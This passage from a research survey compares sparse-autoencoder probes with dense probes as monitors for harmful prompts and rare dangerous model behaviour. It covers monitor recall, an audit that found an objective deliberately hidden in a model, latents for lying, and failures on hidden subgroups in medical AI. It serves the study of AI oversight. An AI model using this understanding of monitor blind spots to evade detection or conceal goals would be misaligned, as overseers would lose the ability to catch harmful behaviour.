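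A sparse probe can lose information at two points, because the SAE leaves out part of the activations and the probe then uses only a few of the latents. To test the first step alone, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary dense probe's on held-out prompts of familiar kinds, but 0.048 lower on new kinds (0.039 after the extra chat training). On the new kinds, the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one rose from at most 0.1% with the ordinary probe to about 5% with the reconstruction, before the extra training. The SAE had evidently lost relevant information, and the familiar prompts were too easy to reveal the loss.

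Missing latents for rare features don't seem to explain most of this loss. If they did, adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data should have helped by making the relevant features more common. It made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents so they could learn something new, though noise in SAE training could have hidden a small effect. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, not a simple combination of a few. They also point out that latents can represent misleading patterns as easily as relevant ones.

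The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had first used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to realize that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting such differences presumably helped the dense probe too.

The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool and said they weren't useless, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's wider move from ambitious reverse engineering toward solving safety problems directly.

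### Scarce and unbalanced data

Sparse probes might do better when labelled examples are scarce, since a dense probe then has thousands of inputs and very little data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained sparse probes with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

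For each task, they simulated an engineer who tries several kinds of classifier and keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data. They then checked whether adding sparse probes to the engineer's options improved the result on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having sparse probes available made the average test result slightly worse.

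They repeated this with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, and separately with positive examples making up 5% to 95% of the data. Sparse probes didn't improve the average in either experiment, even though the engineer chose them for up to 40 tasks in some conditions.

The unbalanced condition is still far from rare danger, since a rate of 5% is 5,000 times as high as 10 in a million. The scarce-data condition is more relevant, because a company may have only a handful of known examples of a rare danger to train on. But that condition used a standard test set, so its results don't show how many false alarms a probe would raise among a million harmless conversations.

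Sparsity seemed to hurt the performance of these probes. They improved when they could use more latents, and when the SAE had a higher L0. Dictionary size mattered much less, although the SAEs ranged from about 16,000 latents to a million. A larger dictionary should contain latents for rarer features, so missing latents probably weren't the main problem here either. However, many of the tasks concerned fairly common concepts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and even a small SAE may have latents for those. The benchmark was hard enough to compare the two kinds of probe on ordinary concepts, but it can't settle how they compare on rare ones.

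A latent can fail on unfamiliar inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and it fired less strongly on translations into 14 other languages than on the English. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", gave readers no reason to expect this. Across eight tasks with inputs changed in various ways, the dense probes generally performed better.

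### More favourable results

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported better results for SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), though they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. They trained probes on artificial prompts to detect requests related to biological weapons. When they translated the test prompts into other languages and encodings, the sparse probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90. The dense probe did slightly better on prompts written by people.

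The researchers gave the SAE extra training data about biology, as was done for the Specialized SAEs. This may help explain why their sparse probe still worked after translation when the "living room" latent didn't. They also took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt (max-pooling), whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token.

Even so, the SAE left out much of what a detector could use. Bricken and colleagues trained another probe on only the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce. This probe did about as well as probes trained on the latents or on the full activations. The researchers suggest that shrinkage from the L1 penalty may have left some of each feature in the residual. Where sparse probes did worse than dense ones, adding the residual removed the difference.

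They also built small decision trees from the latents. The trees are easy to follow, since each branch depends on something like whether the prompt mentions dangerous pathogens. But the trees detected harmful prompts less well than the sparse probes, which combined many more latents.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested an SAE with about half a million latents on GPT-4o at OpenAI. Their main data were passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. Sparse probes with max-pooling over up to 1,000 selected latents beat dense probes that read the last token. Sparse probes also did well at detecting false answers to factual questions, but worse at judging the sentiment of film reviews when training data were limited, probably because the last token already summarizes a review's sentiment.

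Setting weak signals to zero seems to have done little harm in this study. Tillman and Mossing found no substantial difference between probes on the SAE's latents and probes on the values the encoder computes before it zeroes the small ones. But the sparse probes generalized worse than dense ones in two of four tests. They did poorly when the training passages were in English and the test passages weren't.

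Their test set is too small to show whether either kind of probe would be usable for detecting rare dangerous behaviour. It contained 149 passages with harassment and 373 without, so a single false alarm means a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the rate in the opening example.

The advantage of sparse probes also depends on which probes they are compared with. Max-pooling suits latents, each of which should represent something, but it works poorly on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues' sparse probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of tasks when they read just the last token. With max-pooling, which the researchers tried on 60 of their tasks, sparse probes won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added dense probes that learn how to weight tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising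 results for SAEs that disappeared once they found a strong alternative. Tillman and Mossing's dense probes did not learn to weight tokens, so part of the advantage they found for sparse probes might disappear against dense probes that do.

The same caution applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which reports that latents reduced to "on" or "off" work reliably with different amounts of training data. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the paper found that SAEs outperformed dense probes on safety-related data, but only dense probes that read a single token.

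### How hard the tests were

Later tests of harmful-intent detection were much less encouraging than the dense probe's AUC of 0.999. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 detectors that read activations directly, without an SAE, on 15 language models. They reworded existing harmful and harmless requests, for instance by adding persuasive framing.

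Each model's own refusals were also treated as a detector. For a fair comparison, each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that false-alarm rate, detectors that read the last token before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

A detector is useful in addition to refusals only if it catches harmful prompts that the model answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and let $h_r$ and $h_a$ be the detector's recall on harmful prompts that the model refuses and answers. The gain over refusal is

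$$-\pi(1-h_r)+(1-\pi)h_a$$

With $\pi$ at 32% and a gain of 12 points, a detector that flagged every refused prompt would have caught only 18% of the answered ones. A detector that missed a quarter of the refused prompts would have caught 29%. Even this overstates its value, since some of the "answered" prompts got hedged replies or refusals whose wording the researchers' automatic labelling missed.

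The detector's score also tracked the model's decision to refuse, so it would be least likely to flag a harmful request that the model was fully willing to answer. Detectors that read the end of the user's request were less closely tied to that decision, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused. Latent Guard, the best-known of these detectors, was worse at ranking prompts on every model than a simple classifier based on which words the prompts contain.

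None of these detectors used an SAE, so sparsity can't explain their poor results. The results suggest that detectors can often succeed on benchmarks by recognizing topics and wording. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one on the same topic. A sparse and a dense probe could score equally well on an easy benchmark even if one had lost the information needed for harder cases.

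Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give another sign that simple probes can be improved. Using a large collection of prompts, many written to be deceptive, they extended an ordinary dense probe with terms that multiply activations together. On some models, this raised accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompt by up to 10%. A linear probe is easier to read and takes less compute, but its average score could be high even if it performs poorly on those categories.

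Detecting a harmful request is also a different task from detecting harmful behaviour by the model. In one example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognize harmful requests correctly gives this exchange a high score (0.998), and a probe trained to predict unsafe responses correctly gives it a low one (0.069).

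In one of their main comparisons, probes detected harmful requests with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for safety classifiers that read the text. This advantage disappeared for unsafe responses, where the probes scored 0.83 and the classifiers 0.84. The probes' scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of three probe types for each model after seeing the results.

Probes can predict behaviour much better if engineers train them to do so. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained probes using labels that other language models had assigned to each model's responses. The AUC was 0.983 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.889 and 0.938 on three other models. Among harmful requests alone, it was 0.973 on Llama, so that probe wasn't just recognizing harmful topics. But this training requires examples of unsafe responses, which are much harder to collect than harmful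 requests and become rarer as a model behaves better.

Li and colleagues also found that response length alone gave an AUC of 0.995 on Llama in an experiment where the model took on different personas. A probe could therefore score highly there by picking up on length, and a reader who saw only the score might think it had detected something about safety.

A slower, more accurate second check can filter out many false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous conversation that the first detector never passed on. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, sending 35% of items to a second check retained 99% of that check's AUC. For a million conversations, 10 of them dangerous, that would mean sending 350,000 to the second check, and the AUC result doesn't show how many of the 10 would be included. Li and colleagues note that recall on unsafe cases needs to be measured separately.

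### Searching without labelled examples

In all these comparisons, the dense probe gets labelled examples of what it should detect, but nobody can label examples of a danger they haven't thought of. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it might still contain one for that danger, and someone inspecting the active latents could notice it. This is the best argument for using SAEs, and a benchmark of known dangers can't test it.

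SAEs have helped people find problems they weren't looking for, such as the question-mark pattern in Google DeepMind's data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Its activations often conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using only this latent did considerably better than a dense probe, perhaps because the latent itself hadn't been learned from the faulty labels.

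The researchers later found that they could have discovered this problem and another one without an SAE, by examining the texts that a dense probe scored highest. But that method needs a labelled task to start from, and it gives one overall score, whereas an SAE can point to several separate features.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and others, SAEs also helped auditors find a hidden objective planted in a language model. Smith and colleagues cite this work as an example of the exploratory use of SAEs, which they still find promising despite their own negative results.

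An audit like this can succeed with much lower recall than a monitor needs, because an auditor only has to notice the objective once, while a monitor has to flag every dangerous conversation. If a latent has an independent 50% chance of firing on each conversation that the objective affects, an auditor who examines ten such conversations has about a 99.9% chance of seeing it fire at least once. But examining more conversations won't help if the SAE has no latent for the objective. A planted objective may also be easier to find than a behaviour that appears in ten conversations out of a million, because an auditor of ordinary conversations might never see that behaviour.

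SAEs often lack latents for rare features, but a concept can be common in text even if the corresponding behaviour is rare in the model. Novels and news reports contain plenty of lies, for example, so an SAE could learn a latent for lying from them. However, that latent might not fire when the model itself lies.

Someone also has to recognize what a latent means. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person searching the descriptions for Italian places would have missed it.

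Errors like this may be hard to spot for rare latents. Smith and colleagues recommend also averaging description quality with each latent weighted by how often it fires. This makes sense for judging how well people can follow a typical conversation. But a latent that fires on one token in a million then counts a ten-thousandth as much as one that fires on one token in a hundred, so the average barely reflects how well latents for rare dangers are described.

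### Finding something and finding nothing

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous behaviour, and they examine it with an SAE. If the model doesn't have the behaviour, there is a 1% chance they will wrongly conclude that it does. The table shows what probability they should give to the model having the behaviour after the audit, depending on the audit's recall, meaning its chance of finding the behaviour if the model has it.

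| Recall of the audit | Probability after finding it | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |

Even at 10% recall, a detection raises the probability that the behaviour is present from 10% to 53%. Finding nothing is good evidence of safety only if recall is high. At 10% recall, it hardly changes the probability. If the recall is unknown, we can't tell which row applies.

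The strength of a positive finding depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. In the opening example, fewer than 1% of alarms on single conversations are real, so an alarm justifies little more than a closer look. People can read the flagged conversation or try to make the model repeat the behaviour, and discard the alarm if it was false. If the detector flags nothing, they have no particular conversation to check.

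An active latent also needs interpreting. The Anthropic researchers who found latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet warned in the Transformer Circuits Thread against reading too much into their existence. A model can represent the concept of lying without being able to lie or, if it is able, without actually lying. Auditors who find such a latent therefore still need evidence about the model's behaviour.

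One way to test whether latents affect a model's behaviour is to remove them and see whether the model acts differently. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They ranked latents by how closely each matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's "true" or "false" answer. Only 2 of the top 16 latents appeared on both lists. In five repeated tests, removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed an average of 10.5% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random latents changed 1%. A probe can therefore detect information accurately while relying heavily on latents that have little influence on what the model does.

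To estimate recall, researchers need known examples of the behaviour. The benchmarks above mostly measure performance on common kinds of harmful prompt, and high recall on those doesn't guarantee high recall on a rare kind; the "living room" latent, for example, would have passed any test in English.

A monitor with unknown recall can still be worth running alongside other safeguards, because it may catch real dangers that they miss. Relying on it as the main safeguard is riskier, because people would then treat conversations as safe when it finds nothing. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

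*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

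## How average scores hide tail losses, and tests that reveal them

Researchers who simplify a model usually check the result with an average score. The common averages differ in how much they change when the model fails on a rare kind of case:

| Score | What it averages over | What the model loses | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Examples | All recall on a class that is 0.1% of the data | −0.1 points |
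| Average log loss | Examples, with confident mistakes counting more | Probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 1% on 0.1% of examples | +0.0045 |
| AUC | Pairs of one positive and one negative example | Ranking falls from perfect to guessing on a subtype that is 5% of the positives | −0.025 |
| Variance explained | Inputs, with larger activations counting more | The rarest 57% of features in the experiment described below | about −1.4 points |

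Unlike its effect on accuracy, a rare class's effect on average loss has no fixed limit, because the loss on one example grows without bound as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Even so, average loss barely changes in the table.

AUC doesn't depend on how rare a disease is, but it does depend on how rare each subtype is among the people who have the disease:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_k s_k\,\mathrm{AUC}_k$$

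Here $s_k$ is the share of positive examples that belong to subtype $k$, and $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ measures how well the model ranks that subtype above the negative examples. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that, when prevalence differs enough between groups, the area under the precision–recall curve, which some researchers prefer for rare classes, favours the groups where the class is more common. AUC covers every cut-off, but a clinic uses only one, so *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) also reports recall at the cut-off where 5% of negative cases raise a false alarm.

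Variance explained is the usual score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested it on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, the most common present in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.0003%. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. With the frequencies the researchers drew, the rarest 57% of features account for only about 1.4% of all feature occurrences, so missing them hardly affects the score.

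The same three designs also failed when every feature was equally common. They still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while TopK recovered 99.9%. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some components held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well descriptions fit the latents and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, common or rare.

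### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Medical researchers have studied this problem most closely. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subtypes within a labelled class. They examined a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

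The network evidently relied partly on the drain. Patients who have one are already being treated, so the model was worst at finding the people who still needed help. At a cut-off where half of the negative X-rays raised a false alarm, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without. (The paper also gives the share of cases with a drain as 80%. With that share, the formula above gives an overall AUC of about 0.91, not 0.87, so the figures may not all describe the same set of images.)

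A hip-fracture detector had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. Its recall was lower on cervical fractures (91.1% of 81 cases) and subtle ones (90.0% of 38 cases). Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but more than half of the dozen or so that the model missed. The AUCs for these subtypes did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so the difference showed only in recall at the cut-off in use.

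The cleanest evidence about rarity comes from an experiment on everyday photographs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network to recognize 20 broad classes, each containing five equally common kinds, then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy fell from 69% to 65% on marine mammals, the broad class, and from 78% to 64% on dolphins. Doing the same with mountains lowered accuracy by 5 points on the broad class and 19 points on mountains.

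Networks don't always do worse on rare subtypes. In X-rays of bones and joints, metal implants were 11% of the cases and had an AUC of 0.98, because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease was 43% of the cases but had an AUC of 0.76, and its signs were subtle and its labels unreliable. The study shows how an average can mislead, but it doesn't show the effect of a simplicity penalty, because none of its networks had one.

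Thorough labelling may prevent the problem. In a later study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial model trained to recognize 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form. In patients without a drain, neither AUC was more than 0.05 below the overall figure, the margin the researchers had set. The largest drop was for patients who weren't upright. This was the only subgroup not labelled in the training data, but a collapsed lung is also harder to see in these patients.

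The result is encouraging, but it is based on 65 simple and 39 tension cases without a drain. The test images came from the same population as the training data, and several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the model. More recently, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a mammography classifier was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance of the breast's normal structure. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

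### Too few cases and too many groups

Scoring each group separately seems the obvious remedy, but it takes many cases. To estimate a recall $r$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, one needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

true cases. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is 138. If the class makes up 0.1% of the data, finding 138 cases by random sampling means labelling about 138,000 examples. At a minute each, that would take 2,300 hours.

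Some groups in real studies are far too small to measure performance reliably. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports a confidence interval for balanced accuracy that is 21 points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for other groups, and a 100-point interval rules out no possible score. The formula is also only a guide for one score. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that a reliable interval can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the score and other choices.

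Testing many groups makes the problem worse. If an auditor tests each group separately at the usual 5% level, some will look bad by chance even when the model performs equally well on all of them. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The last column below gives the number of true cases each group needs for the same 5-point margin after the correction.

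| Groups tested | Chance of at least one false alarm | True cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 138 |
| 8 | 34% | 269 |
| 20 | 64% | 329 |
| 120 | 99.8% | 449 |

An auditor who combines two sexes, five age bands, four scanner types and three hospitals gets 120 groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. These limits make the statistics manageable but exclude the smallest groups, where a rare failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

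### When the labels are ambiguous

Some of the harm that Balestriero and colleagues found in individual ImageNet classes may come from poor labels. The standard network, which used one cropping strength for every class, was 77.14% accurate. Using the best cropping strength for each class would have raised accuracy to 79.37%, though picking the best of several results for each class exaggerates the gain. When the researchers reused the networks to classify plants and animals, cropping during the original training also lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

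In their study of data augmentation, Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with labels that accept every plausible answer instead of only one per image. This reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points of accuracy under strong cropping from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. For barn spiders, the best-known example, accuracy fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels as cropping got stronger, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

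Some of the harm was real, since about 53% of the confusions among the most affected classes were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, and only 16% were between labels that mean practically the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Rarity also seemed to matter. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 104 have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of those 104 were among the most affected. The researchers' two lists of most affected classes had 50 entries each, so one would expect at most 10% by chance.

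Measuring recall alone may lead researchers to adjust the wrong class. A tightly cropped photograph of a car can look like a photograph of a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. This lowers recall for wheels, but the fix is to crop cars less. Balestriero and colleagues had removed cropping from the classes that lost accuracy, which didn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened it for the 50 classes whose false positives had grown most. Accuracy on the 50 most affected classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

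Augmentation doesn't always widen the differences in accuracy between classes. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that with ordinary training, augmentation narrowed the range of class accuracies on ImageNet by 3 points. On four other datasets it widened the range by a point or less.

### Groups nobody has named

Developers can't compute a separate score for a group that isn't labeled, and many don't report on even the obvious groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States. The review found reporting on age groups for fewer than 19% of the devices and on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

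Clustering can suggest groups that nobody has recorded. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect enlarged hearts using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Its recall on the test images was 47%. Across 17 recorded groups, defined by attributes such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, recall ranged from 39% to 60%. Across 15 groups found by clustering, it ranged from 10% to 98%.

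This contrast is partly circular, because the clustering used the network's own predictions. The group with 98% recall consisted almost entirely of images that the network had classified as positive, so the network also misclassified 98% of the group's healthy patients. No other group had a significantly different AUC. Two groups with similar recorded attributes had recalls of 39% and 15%, which is a more useful finding. The groups may differ in some unrecorded way, which a radiologist could look for in the images.

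However, clusters have to be fairly large. The smallest in this study had 223 images, about 1% of the test set, so a group that made up 0.1% would probably disappear inside a larger cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also points out that a network learns to ignore variation that doesn't help with its task, so its internal features may not separate the images on which it fails. A simplicity penalty could make this worse by removing the feature that would have set a rare group apart. Clustering with features from a model trained without the penalty should therefore be safer. Bissoto and colleagues also used features from a separate, general-purpose model.

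### Testing a simplicity penalty

Before relying on the simplified model, engineers can test a penalty by first training the model at several penalty strengths and plotting recall on rare cases beside the average. Jiang and colleagues did this for augmentation, testing eight strengths and reporting accuracy on the worst tenth of classes next to the mean.

The main drawback is the computing power required. Testing eight regularizer strengths with 20 runs each, as many as Balestriero and colleagues averaged, would take 160 training runs, which is easy for a sparse regression but too much for a large language model. Fewer runs give less precise estimates. If recall on a rare class varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 2 points with five runs each and 1 point with 20.

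Each point on the plot needs enough rare cases, so the test set should contain more of them than a random sample would. A hospital might search its records for 138 confirmed cases instead of labelling 138,000 X-rays. Recall stays valid if the added cases are typical of their kind, but precision must be recalculated for the true prevalence. If people search for cases with an existing detector, they will mostly collect ones that are easy to detect, and the measured recall will be too high. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking the relevant subsets in the test data, which requires recording the attributes that define them.

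Comparing the simplified model with an unrestricted one can reveal failures on unlabelled examples. If the two disagree on 2% of 100,000 examples, experts can review those 2,000 in about 33 hours at a minute each, whereas labelling all 100,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours. The experts may notice what the disagreements have in common, as the radiologist did with chest drains. As with pruning identified exemplars, some disagreements arise by chance, so engineers need to know how often two unrestricted models disagree. Reviewing disagreements can't reveal cases that both models get wrong.

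*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to labelled groups of patients. It looks for groups in which logistic regression, which is fairly easy to read, ranks cases noticeably better or worse than a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The largest estimated gap was in a group with substantial statistical uncertainty. In simulations, the paper's confidence intervals became reasonably accurate only with about 200 patients per group.

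Engineers can also create rare cases whose true answers they know. Korznikov and colleagues did this for SAEs with artificial features, as did Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. For classifiers, the dolphin experiment offers a simple method. Engineers remove most of a common class's examples from the training data but keep all of its test cases, so they have enough to measure recall. They then train models on the full and the reduced class, each with and without the penalty, which takes at least four sets of training runs. If removing examples lowers recall equally with and without the penalty, the loss comes from scarcity, but if recall falls further with the penalty, the penalty adds to the harm. The method's weakness is that a dolphin is still as easy to recognize as before, while a real rare danger may be subtle.

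Finally, engineers can choose the penalty strength based on the worst group's score instead of the average. Izmailov and colleagues chose the settings for their worst-group training method this way. For collapsed lungs, they reported the lower of the AUCs with and without a drain. Choosing this way usually lowers the average score. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, milder cropping raised accuracy on the 50 most affected classes from 53.9% to 59.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 76.8% to 74.7%.

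The worst group is often the smallest, so its score is the noisiest. With 20 cases and a true recall of 90%, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the chosen regularization strength needs a final check on a fresh set of rare cases.

An engineer who values readability might instead choose the strongest penalty that keeps the loss of recall within a stated margin, much as Seah and colleagues did for AUC. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show that the loss is within the margin, because a small test rarely finds one. If the simplified and unrestricted models have the same true recall and disagree on 4% of the rare cases, the engineer would need about 125 rare cases to show with 95% confidence that the penalty lowers recall by less than 5 points. Even with that many, the test would fail to show this one time in five.
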